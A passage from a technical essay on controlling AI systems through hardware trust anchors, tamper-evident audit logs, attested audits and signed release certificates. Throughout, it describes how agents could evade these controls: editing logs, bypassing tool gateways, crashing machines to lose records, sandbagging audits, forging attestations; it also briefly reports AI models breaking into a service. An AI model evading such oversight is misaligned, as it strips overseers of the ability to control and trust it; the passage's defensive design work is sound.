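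More than 200 models from five manufacturers used that key. Counting other test keys as well, Binarly found 813 affected products from ten manufacturers, with firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. By September 2024, people had submitted 10,095 different firmware files to Binarly's online checker, and 791 of them, about 8%, contained a test key. Worried owners are more likely to submit files, so the sample is not random. Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers published advisories or updates.

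For twelve years, these machines had carried out their signature checks correctly. The checks did not reveal that the key came from a test kit, although the certificate's name contained a warning. A laboratory can easily avoid this particular failure by having someone outside the build team compare the key in the first finished machine with the key generated for it.

Processors contain secrets too, including the keys they use to sign attestations. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted signing keys from AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors, known as Naples. AMD fixed the firmware flaws that had allowed this, but the chips still accepted the old firmware, so a dishonest cloud provider could reinstall it and extract the key. Updates did not change the key because it came from fixed fuses. A provider could also use a key from one machine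 to attack customers on another, even if the second machine had no flaw. The researchers concluded that software changes alone could not solve this.

AMD redesigned the keys. In its third generation, known as Milan, each chip has a root seed, s₂₅₅, from which it computes a series of hashes:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives a secret derived from sᵥ. It can compute the secrets of older versions but not those of newer ones, because nobody knows how to invert the hash. If an attacker steals the secret of version 3, AMD can release version 4 and verifiers can require it. But anyone who has the root seed can compute the secret of every version.

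In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack that extracts the root seed from Milan processors using software alone. It exploits a flaw in the permanent boot code and a weakness in how the chip protects its fuses. The attacker needs full control of the host machine and the ability to rewrite its firmware, both of which a cloud operator normally has. With the seed, the attacker can forge a valid attestation for any firmware version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with the new keys.

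In the example laboratory, a manager or an agent with control of a Milan server could run a gate that ignores signatures while sending the auditor a valid attestation for the approved gate. Attestation exists largely to protect outsiders from whoever administers the machine, but here the administrator is the person best placed to defeat it. Kettle accepts AMD's attestations, so a dishonest operator of a Milan build machine could forge a program's history in the same way.

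AMD had acknowledged the boot code flaw in 2021 without giving technical details. When Shen and Qin reported a working exploit in January 2026, AMD asked them to wait until May 12 before publishing and then issued a security notice. In April, they reported extracting the seed. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed.

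That reply is hard to accept, because the earlier flaw is in code that AMD cannot change on existing chips, so attackers can still exploit it. After 2021, AMD protected customers by letting them demand an attestation from newer firmware, but an attacker with the root seed can forge that attestation. Shen and Qin propose several changes for future chips, including proper write protection for the fuses. They also suggest deriving the keys from the firmware's contents, though AMD could then no longer issue several firmware releases under one security version.

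### Will the algorithm hold?

Signature algorithms depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA depends on factoring large numbers, and ECDSA, the common alternative, depends on the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. Anyone who solves the problem for a public key obtains the private key without breaking into any system, and an anchor's public key is normally available to anyone who has the device or its firmware.

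Security agencies usually treat encryption as more urgent than signatures. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Forgers gain nothing by collecting signatures in advance, so the owner of a signing key is safe if they retire it everywhere before anyone breaks the algorithm. But the owner of a fixed anchor cannot retire it, and a server or network device bought in 2026 may still be in use in the late 2030s.

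In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that researchers at each company had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software fix would not remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the algorithms that the US standards institute NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They are not publishing their methods.

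The statement names no algorithm and does not mention signatures, so it does not show that anyone can forge an RSA or ECDSA signature today. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* notes that none of the public statements announces a break of 2,048-bit RSA, a common size for signing keys. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies may have been less reassuring in private. Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026) relays an Axios report that they gave the NSA this warning.

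Signature keys are probably still part of the problem. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards because these rest on different mathematics, which suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods. Those methods use the same mathematics for signatures as for encryption. The NSA's guidance of December 2 also supports this. Matishak and Martin report that the agency told operators of national security systems to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software, though it did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. A laboratory can therefore use an existing RSA or ECDSA anchor for now, but should not rely on it for the next ten years or burn a new one into hardware.

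The discovery also matters for the control of AI because AI models took part in finding these weaknesses, and the governed system may be a similar model or a stronger one. Anyone calculating a system's reach assumes that it cannot produce a key's signatures without the private key. If the system found a practical way to forge the root signature, every gate would be within its reach at once, with no change to its permissions. No public evidence shows that any model can do this. A laboratory that tests its models' cryptographic abilities before release, as both companies do, should include the algorithms that its own gates use.

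Post-quantum algorithms are the obvious replacement, but some are safer than others for a fixed anchor. The NSA's approved list for firmware signatures, given in slides by Stern (2026), includes LMS and XMSS, whose security depends only on a hash function. Each private key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and the public key is a single hash that commits to all of them. The signer must never reuse a one-time key, because an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge others. Restoring a signing machine from a backup can cause this reuse. Firmware makers sign rarely enough to manage these constraints, and in return they avoid relying on newer mathematics.

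Newer signature schemes have faced new attacks this year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system used HAWK. In November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Independent reviewers found that, at the sizes in use, the attack needs far more computation than methods already known, and they recommended continuing the move to the standard. That advice is reasonable for software, which can switch algorithms again later, but boot code that accepts only one algorithm cannot switch.

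### What a repair would take

Whether the owner can repair an anchor depends mainly on where the failed part is stored.

| Failure | Can the owner repair existing machines? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from the compiler, in the gate program | Yes | A trustworthy compiler, a rebuild of everything the old one produced, and a new gate on every server |
| Bug in firmware | Yes, if the chip can refuse the old version | A signed update for every machine |
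| Backdoor or bug in boot code or circuits | No, though later firmware can sometimes work around it | New chips |
| Leaked Boot Guard key | No, because the fuses hold its hash | New motherboards, or tight control over who can write firmware |
| PKfail test key | Usually, because the key is in rewritable memory | A firmware update for each model; owners of unsupported models have to replace the key by hand |
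| Extracted Milan root seed | No | New processors, and verifiers that reject attestations from Milan |
| Broken signature algorithm | No, if the boot code supports only that algorithm | New hardware |

Some chips have spare fuse slots for a second key, but a second key does not help if the signature algorithm is broken and the boot code cannot run a different one. Adding a stronger check to the firmware does not help either, because an attacker who can forge the first signature in the chain can install firmware without that check.

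The NSA reached a similar conclusion about cost in its December guidance, as summarised in MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency warns that hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase and tells operators to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. It also asks buyers to leave enough memory and processing power for future algorithms, which slightly raises the price of every machine but may avoid the need to replace it.

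An attacker can keep using the stolen key or exploiting the broken algorithm until the hardware is replaced. If the laboratory replaces its servers every five years and learns of a theft after two, it must buy new machines early or stay exposed for three more years. It may also learn of the theft late, as the owners of the PKfail machines did.

Early replacement is close to impossible for a company with millions of devices in customers' homes, but a laboratory with forty gate servers could do it in a few weeks, for far less than it costs to train a model. If the laboratory keeps its gates few and separate, it can reasonably decide that a fixed anchor is worth the occasional cost of replacing them. Replacement is also harder for the governed system to exploit than a software update, because software alone cannot install a new server. The laboratory should still keep its AI agents away from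 the purchase orders and have people check the keys in each new machine before installing it.

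## Anchoring audit: records the governed system cannot rewrite

A gate with a sound anchor will still load a bad model if somebody altered the test results that the key holders read before signing. Suppose the example laboratory keeps a log of everything relevant to a release, including test results, approvals and the actions of its agents. The agents help maintain the log's server, so at first they can edit the log. Engineers protect such a log in stages, each addressing an attack that the previous stage leaves possible.

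### From a hash chain to outside witnesses

The simplest protection against editing is a hash chain. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, the log server computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

starting from a fixed value h₀. Measured boot uses the same calculation. A change to one entry changes its hash and every later one. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash yesterday can recompute the chain today and will notice any edit to yesterday's entries.

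An agent can still edit an entry and recompute every later hash, and readers who kept no earlier hash will see a consistent chain. The server should therefore sign the latest hash with a key that the agents cannot use. Checking a chain is also slow. To show that an old entry belongs to the chain, the laboratory has to hand over every later entry, because each one goes into the final hash. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, that could mean handing over about a million entries, many of them confidential.

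A Merkle tree makes the proof short. The server hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. It signs the root instead of the end of a chain. For an entry e and neighbouring hashes a and b,

leaf(e) = H(0 ‖ e)

node(a, b) = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)

The prefixes 0 and 1 keep an attacker from passing off an inner hash as an entry. To prove that e is in the log, the server supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, s₁ to s_d. The auditor starts with x₀ = leaf(e) and computes

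xⱼ = node(xⱼ₋₁, sⱼ) or node(sⱼ, xⱼ₋₁)

depending on which side the neighbour is on. The entry is in the log if x_d equals the signed root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes. A log twice as long needs one more hash. The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* took 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro to build and sign a tree over 100,000 records, and about 4 microseconds to check one proof. With a similar number of hashes, a server can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Engineers call this a consistency proof.

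The tree also lets an operator withhold an entry without hiding that it exists. If Anthropic had kept the evidence behind METR's assessment in such a log, it could have removed confidential text and left the hashes. Outsiders could then count the missing entries, and a court that later obtained the text could confirm that nobody had changed it. A reader can identify a short withheld entry, such as "test failed", by hashing a guess and comparing it with the hash left in the log. The server can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing.

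A thief who copies the signing key can rewrite an old entry, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. Forward-secure signing protects the past by changing the key regularly and erasing the old one. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described an early version in the late 1990s. In simplified form, the server computes a tag for the entries of each period t and then replaces the key:

tagₜ = MAC(kₜ, entriesₜ)

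kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. A thief who takes k₁₀₀ can compute every later key but no earlier one. An auditor who keeps k₀ in a safe can recompute all the keys and check all the MACs. AMD's Milan keys use the same kind of chain in the opposite direction.

That auditor could also forge all the tags, which is a problem if several parties who distrust each other read the log. A public-key version avoids this problem. The laboratory generates one key pair for each hour of the coming year, publishes the Merkle root of the 8,760 public keys, and erases each private key when its hour ends. Anyone can then check a signature, and a thief gets only the keys for the current hour and later ones. The thief can delete records from earlier hours but cannot re-sign them. If the server signs something every hour, even when nothing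 has happened, readers will notice the gap.

All this depends on the server erasing its keys. An intruder may find old ones in a backup, and an operator who generated the keys could have kept a copy. An operator can also run two logs without old keys, one for the auditor that includes a failed test and one for the key holders that leaves it out. Both logs have valid signatures and consistent trees, so the auditor and the key holders won't notice unless they compare roots.

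A witness makes that comparison for them. It is an outside party that countersigns the state of a log so that nobody can later rewrite it unnoticed. The witness remembers the last root it signed, demands a consistency proof from that root to the new one, and signs only if the proof is correct. It never needs to see the entries. Readers accept a root only with signatures from at least k of w witnesses. Two conflicting logs would each need k signatures, so at least

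2k − w

witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If readers require three of five, one dishonest witness can be enough. If they require four of five, the operator needs three dishonest ones, but two witnesses that are offline can then stop the log.

The formula assumes that the witnesses are separate parties. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a format for records of AI decisions, requires each reader to decide explicitly which witnesses count as independent, because one party can hold many keys. If the laboratory's agents maintain the software of all five witnesses, the laboratory in effect has one witness, which the agents could tamper with.

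### Integrity, completeness, freshness and truth

These four stages ensure a log's integrity, meaning that nobody can change or remove a witnessed entry unnoticed. An auditor also needs completeness (every event that belongs in the log is there), freshness (the reader has the current log) and truth (the entries match what happened).

Freshness is the easiest of the three to add. Without it, an attacker could show the key holders last week's log, from before a failed test, with all its original signatures. To prevent this, the witness can sign the time together with the root so that readers can reject any root older than, say, an hour. A reader in direct contact with the log server can send a nonce instead.

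Ensuring that the record is complete is harder, because numbered entries reveal a missing entry but not an event that never received a number. If a system permits an action before saving the record, a crash in between destroys the record, and an agent able to crash the machine could do so on purpose. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures how much closing this gap slows a system down. Its prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request against a policy and returns a signed receipt. It handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it left the saving to the operating system, but only about 240 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds when it waited for the disk to confirm every record.

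Each receipt records whether the disk had confirmed the write. RuntimeGuard-AI fails closed, stopping if a write fails instead of continuing with a gap. For a laboratory that approves a few releases a week, 16 milliseconds is negligible. But if the laboratory logged every action of 30,000 agents this way, as many as on Anthropic's platform, one such engine would fall behind if each agent acted more than once every two minutes. The laboratory would have to run many engines or confirm records in batches.

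Even when a log is complete, its operator can leave entries out of a query response. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that an operator who returns ten matching entries when there are twenty passes every check, because each of the ten has a valid proof. An auditor can download the whole log and search it, or send the same query to several independent logs. The operator could also sign a statement that the response is exhaustive, which would at least give the auditor evidence of a lie if the missing entries turned up later.

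The structure of a log doesn't show whether its entries are true. A program that holds the signing key can sign a false entry, and the entry will have a valid hash, a valid proof and any number of witnesses. But a good format can prevent readers from inferring more than an entry supports. AIREP has separate records for a decision, the instruction that carries it out, its execution and the observed effect, so a record that the laboratory sent a stop instruction is not evidence that the agent received the instruction or stopped. AIREP also compares a hash of the approved action with a hash of the executed one. This would expose an agent that got one command approved and ran another, as long as whatever ran the command reported it accurately.

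One yes-or-no field in AIREP records whether the controlled system can write to the authority that controls it. The producer of the record fills in the answer, and AIREP cannot verify it. A laboratory that had never worked out what its agents could reach might enter "no" in good faith when the correct answer was "yes".

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Most tools for monitoring agents collect records from the agent's own process or its operator's machines. Figuera's protocol, Sello, collects them from the services the agent calls, such as a payment system or a code repository. The agent presents an authorisation token with each call. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature covers that key, so the agent cannot substitute another. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the outcome, the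 time, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner later searches the log by the token's hash, checks the signatures and proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

Receipts help keep the record truthful, because an agent or operator cannot forge one without a service's private key. They also help keep it complete, because an agent cannot hide a call by omitting it from its own log. Receipts add little overhead. On a laptop, each one took 467 bytes and about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in roughly 32 seconds. These times exclude sending receipts to a real log.

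However, many actions produce no receipt. An agent that alters test results on the laboratory's own disk calls no outside service. An agent that breaks into a service, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, would probably not present its owner's token while doing so. A service can also collude with the operator by signing a false receipt, or issue a second receipt for a single event. Figuera partly addresses collusion by comparing services, since a real action often involves several of them and each should have a receipt.

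Outside audit is also difficult because only the owner can read Sello's receipts, and the owner is whoever deployed the agent, which in the example is the laboratory. To give the auditor independent access, the tokens would have to contain the auditor's key, and the auditor would then have to trust the service that issues them. If the agents administer that service, they can issue tokens with a different key, and the auditor will find nothing readable in the log.

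Services also have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption at zero in May 2026. A laboratory could start with suppliers it already pays, such as its cloud provider, and make receipts a condition of the contract.

### Records made inside protected hardware

Without an independent service, the laboratory can put the recorder beyond the operator's control. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* tests a way to tie a record to the machine that produced it. The researcher hashed the outcome of an agent's action, combined the hash with a nonce from the verifier, and had a security chip sign the result together with the machine's measurements, one of which represented the model. The verifier accepted the genuine statement and detected a changed model measurement, an old statement replayed under a new nonce, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. The chip was a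 software emulator and the model measurement was a stand-in, so the experiment shows that the checks work together but provides no evidence about real hardware under attack.

TRACE, the specification for attested records of agent actions, applies the idea to whole sessions. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance. The reference software, *cMCP*, is a gateway between an agent and its tools that runs in a trusted execution environment. The processor measures the gateway's policy at startup. The gateway then allows, blocks or redacts each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that never leaves the protected hardware. Swapping the policy changes the measurement, as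 in *MemTrust*, and editing the chain invalidates the signature.

The record format described in *TRACE* has fields for the model, the hardware and its measurement, the policy's hash, the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript, but not all of these are equally well supported. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that a record currently covers only what passes through the gateway: which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call, and which policy was in force. Siddique is an executive at OPAQUE and has no obvious reason to understate what the product does. The format can also hold a hash of the model's weights, but a gateway that sees only tool calls cannot compute that hash for a model running at another company, so an auditor should ask where the value came from.

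A call that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry, so to get a complete record, the laboratory has to make the gateway the only holder of the tools' credentials and confirm this with a calculation of reach. The attestation does not cover the tool's response, so a compromised tool can return false data and the gateway will record a normal call. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, adds that the records do not cover the model's internal reasoning or show that its decisions were right.

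The reliability of cMCP's records also depends on its settings. By default, cMCP blocks forbidden calls, but its attestation may be up to 24 hours old. In advisory mode, it logs forbidden calls and lets them proceed, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks them. In its automatic setting, the gateway falls back to ordinary software if it finds no protected hardware, and anyone with the key can then rebuild a valid chain after the fact. An auditor who checks the signature but ignores the fields for hardware and enforcement mode could therefore accept a forged history.

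### Who could falsify each record

| Record | Who holds the signing key | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| AIREP | The producer of the record, usually whoever runs the AI system | The producer, by signing false reports or omitting events |
| RuntimeGuard-AI receipt | The operator's policy engine | Anyone who controls the engine or its key |
| TRACE, protected hardware | The gateway, inside the hardware | The authors of the gateway's code, the chip maker, or anyone who extracts the hardware's keys |
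| TRACE, software mode | The operator | The operator |
| Sello receipt | Each service that the agent calls | That service, alone or together with the operator |

In the example laboratory, the agents maintain much of the operator's software, so the keys for AIREP and RuntimeGuard-AI would probably be within their reach. Both formats still help against later denial. A customer who keeps a RuntimeGuard-AI receipt can demand the matching record and a proof that it is in the log, and an operator who deleted the record cannot comply. However, the prototype has no witnesses, so an operator could show two customers different histories. AIREP's highest assurance level requires only one witness. AIREP is still experimental. An outside developer's verifier matched the expected results in 17 of 18 test cases, and Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected result.

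Sello and hardware-backed TRACE records are stronger for this purpose, and because they fail in different ways, a laboratory could use both and compare them. If a TRACE record lists 40 calls to a payment service and the log contains 43 receipts from it, three calls may have bypassed the gateway. To hide those calls, an agent would have to corrupt the service or the log as well as the gateway. For actions that stay inside the laboratory, only the hardware record is available, so the auditor has to rely on the chip maker and the gateway's code.

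### Attested audits

The records described so far cover what agents did, but key holders also need to know what a model is, and they depend on tests for that. In the example laboratory, the key holders have to believe that the auditor tested the file whose hash is in the report and described the result accurately. One side also has to disclose a secret, since either the auditor receives the weights or the laboratory receives the test questions.

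An attested audit runs the test inside protected hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that works roughly as follows.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A trusted execution environment starts and attests to its software and to a fresh encryption key. The laboratory checks the attestation and sends the weights encrypted to that key, and the auditor sends the test in the same way. Neither can read what the other sent.
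3. The environment runs the test. The hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the environment publishes this certificate in a public log.
4. A second protected environment serves the model to users. It hashes the weights as it loads them and refuses to start if the hash differs from the one in the certificate. It then attests to each user and signs a statement linking every answer to the model and its test result.

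In simplified notation, a user compares two statements signed by hardware:

audit = Sign(m_A, h, c, r)

service = Sign(m_S, h′, n)

Here m_A and m_S are the measurements of the testing and serving programs, h and h′ are hashes of the weights, c is the test configuration, r is the result and n is the user's nonce. The user checks the signatures, measurements and nonce as usual, then confirms that h = h′. If all the checks pass, the result r belongs to the model that is answering.

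*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) extends the method to programs whose source code is secret, which could include the laboratory's gate. As in Kettle, one protected environment builds the program and certifies that source code with hash h_S produced a program with measurement m_B. Another examines the same source and certifies that code with hash h_S passed certain checks. When the running program attests to m_B, an outsider can conclude that it came from the examined source without seeing that source. Model weights don't need to be built, so the audit certificate and the server's attestation are enough. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner for Python code inside Intel's SGX, an early form of protected environment, and does not include cost measurements.

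Schnabl and colleagues measured costs by running a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU).

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

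The enclave made the test about 2.2 times as expensive. The lack of a GPU added far more to the cost, and together they made the test about 48 times as expensive. At these rates, an audit of ten million tokens would cost $580 and take one machine two months, compared with about $12 and 14 hours on the GPU.

Newer hardware removes most of this difference because GPUs now have protected modes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) reports 25% to 38% more delay when an agent and its safety filter ran in a protected environment, which its developers consider acceptable for a chatbot. The slowdown is therefore no longer a good reason for a large laboratory to refuse an attested audit.

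Availability is a bigger obstacle for users. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that two large services for running models, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, do not offer attested inference through their programming interfaces. Their customers can read an audit certificate but cannot confirm that the model answering them is the one the certificate describes.

The protocol also has a loophole. Schnabl and colleagues allow a provider to test a compressed version of the model and serve the original, with a certificate that the compressed version came from the original, because the Amazon enclave had too little memory for the full model. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, and the original on the GPU scored 58.9%. Their rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but other safety tests might show a larger difference. Now that protected GPUs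 are available, key holders should insist on a test of the exact file that the gate will load.

A laboratory that knows an audit's questions in advance can build a model to pass it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) distinguishes f, the check the auditor runs on a particular dataset, from F, the property the auditor cares about. If the provider sees the audit data before committing to a model, it can produce one for which f holds and F does not. For example, an insurer could submit a model that does well on the audit data but denies many valid claims. Protected hardware keeps the questions secret during the test, but it doesn't help if they leaked beforehand or the auditor reuses them after the laboratory has learned them.

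A developer can also run many audits and show only the good results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the certificate for that pass would be genuine. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates should prescribe the audit configuration in advance. This stops a developer from choosing an easy test, but not from repeating the prescribed one.

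The hardware will sign a test's result even if the test is bad. If Infinity Machine's reversed scoring program had run in an attested audit, the hardware would have certified its scores. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform to hide a dangerous ability. People outside the governed system should therefore write or at least review the test program. Imamura also proposes that a neutral third party host the protected machines, because someone with physical access may be able to extract their attestation keys.

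The example laboratory can close several of these gaps with the witnessed log. It first publishes the hash of the weights, and the auditor draws fresh questions only after the witnesses have countersigned that entry. The test program does not start until the log contains an announcement of the run. If an announcement has no result, the key holders know that somebody interrupted or withheld a test, and they can ask why before they sign.

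## Anchoring release: approvals the governed system cannot forge

So far, the example laboratory's approval has been three signatures on the hash of a weights file. The signatures tie the approval to one file but do not limit where or for how long the laboratory may run the model. They also cover only weights, and a laboratory has other things to release.

Weights are the easiest to control. The file is finished before the audit starts, so the auditor can take weeks, and the gate only has to check the file when a server loads it. Changes to the running system, such as a new prompt, tool or safety filter, may happen many times a day, and their effects depend on everything already in place. Individual actions, such as payments or deletions, happen too often for people to read every request, and an approval can go out of date within seconds if the account balance changes.

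In all of these cases, the governed system can produce something without having permission to put it into effect. Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, states the principle as "computation is not authority to release". Das wants to protect sensitive data inside a model, such as its internal activations, by placing the final check at the last point before the data leaves. If the check comes earlier, an attacker may get the data out by another route, such as a debugging port.

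### The release certificate

The laboratory can write its limits into a release certificate, a short file that the key holders sign instead of the bare hash.

| Field | Contents | Attack that works without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Hash of a list of every file the server will load | Substitution: the attacker gets a harmless model approved and loads another |
| Audit result | Hash of the auditor's signed report | The laboratory releases a model that nobody tested |
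| Permitted use | Servers, customers and tools | Reuse elsewhere: a model approved for a sealed test machine runs with access to payments |
| Version counter | A number that rises with each release | Rollback: the attacker reinstalls an old model with a known flaw, using its genuine certificate |
| Expiry | A date and time | Replay: an approval for a one-week trial still works three years later |
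| Signers | The key holders' signatures | Forgery: anyone who can write a file can write an approval |

A certificate for a single action also needs a nonce that works only once. Otherwise an agent could repeat an approved payment until the certificate expires. The signatures have to cover the whole certificate so that an attacker can't combine the digest from one certificate with the permitted use from another.

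The gate goes through the certificate in this order:

1. It checks the signatures against the list of public keys that the root key signed, and requires at least three different release keys. If it counted signatures instead of keys, a thief with one key could sign three times. No other field is reliable until this check passes.
2. It compares the expiry with a clock outside the governed system's reach, such as the time that the log's witnesses sign.
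3. It compares the version counter with the highest one it has accepted, and refuses anything lower.
4. It compares the permitted use with the server's identity and the tools connected to it.
5. It checks the auditor's signature on the report, and confirms that the report covers the same digest and records a pass.
6. It copies the files into memory that only the gate can write to, hashes the copy and compares the result with the digest.
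7. It records the decision in the witnessed log, stores the new counter and starts the model from that copy.

Hashing comes late because it can take minutes for several hundred gigabytes, while the earlier checks take milliseconds. The private copy prevents the post-approval swap that Jing found in testing.

The gate fails closed, so an attacker who blocks its access to the clock can delay a release. Delaying a new model usually does less harm than running it without approval. The gate should also repeat the expiry check while the model runs, because a server that never restarts would otherwise keep an expired model in service.

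If a new model misbehaves, the laboratory may want to go back to an older one. The key holders can then sign a new certificate for the old weights with a higher counter. Restoring a backup must not reset the counter, or an attacker could roll it back along with the rest of the machine.

### How many key holders should sign

If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing a given key during its service life, a gate that accepts one signature from one key has a 5% chance of failing to theft. With n keys, a rule that requires k signatures fails if the thief gets at least k. If each theft is independent and has probability p, the chance of failure is

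P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from n. For the laboratory's rule of three out of five,

P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. Requiring more signatures makes theft less of a danger but makes it easier for the owners to lock themselves out. Suppose each holder also has a 5% chance of losing their key.

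| Signatures required | Thief can approve a release | Owners can no longer approve one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five keys is a sensible compromise if theft and loss are about equally likely and equally bad. A laboratory that can easily replace a lost key might prefer four of five. If the public keys are permanently in hardware, a lockout can mean replacing the machines.

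The independence assumption matters more than the choice between these rules. Suppose the five security modules run the same firmware, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key. The chance of failure under the three-of-five rule is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, almost ten times as high as it would be if the modules failed independently. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to 1.0%.

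Shared staff have the same effect. If one administrator can reset the passcodes of three key holders, a thief needs to compromise only that administrator. If the laboratory employs all five holders, its management can pressure them all at once or replace those who refuse. The holders also share a weakness if they all read the test results on a web page that the agents maintain.

It is therefore more useful to count the independent parties that an attacker would have to compromise. If the laboratory employs three of the holders, the attacker needs to compromise only the laboratory. If the laboratory and the auditor each employ two and a regulator employs one, an attacker who works through these organisations has to compromise two of them, and no organisation can approve or block a release alone. The holders should also use modules from different manufacturers and get the report directly from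 the auditor.

### Signing model weights

In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a model-signing library through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library hashes the files in a model's directory and signs the list of hashes. Developers can sign with their own keys, or avoid managing long-lived keys by using Sigstore, which links each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log.

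Such a signature supplies a digest and a signer for the release certificate. Google assumes the training machines are uncompromised, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that someone has already tampered with. The partners plan to add signed metadata, such as evaluation results.

Adoption is uneven. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but companies that download models still have to set up the signature check themselves. A signature gives no protection unless it is checked. Red Hat ships a component that checks a model's signature before the program that serves the model starts.

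The digest also has to cover the templates and wrapper code around a model, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those files that succeeds if the developer signs only the weights. Signing the entire bundle stops the attack, provided the server verifies the bundle before use.

Compression causes a harder problem. People who run open models on their own computers usually run a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. Someone other than the original developer often makes this version, and the developer's signature does not match the new file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files. None contained enough information for an outsider to recreate the compressed file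 exactly. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. They recreated seven on ordinary PC processors after supplying settings the publishers had left out, including one that controls how the compiler rounds numbers. Holding that setting fixed gave identical output on every platform they tested, with a negligible loss of quality. Publishers could therefore make most of these files checkable with little effort.

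The example laboratory can avoid much of the problem by compressing the model before the audit. Recreating the compressed file is still worthwhile, because behavioural tests could miss a backdoor planted during compression.

### Certificates for a permitted use

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate that would work as a licence to operate an AI system for a given purpose in a given country. The certificate would contain the permitted scope, the version of the policy applied, the decision and any conditions, a hash of the audit records, an expiry date and a revocation status. A hospital or an insurer could check it before letting the system run.

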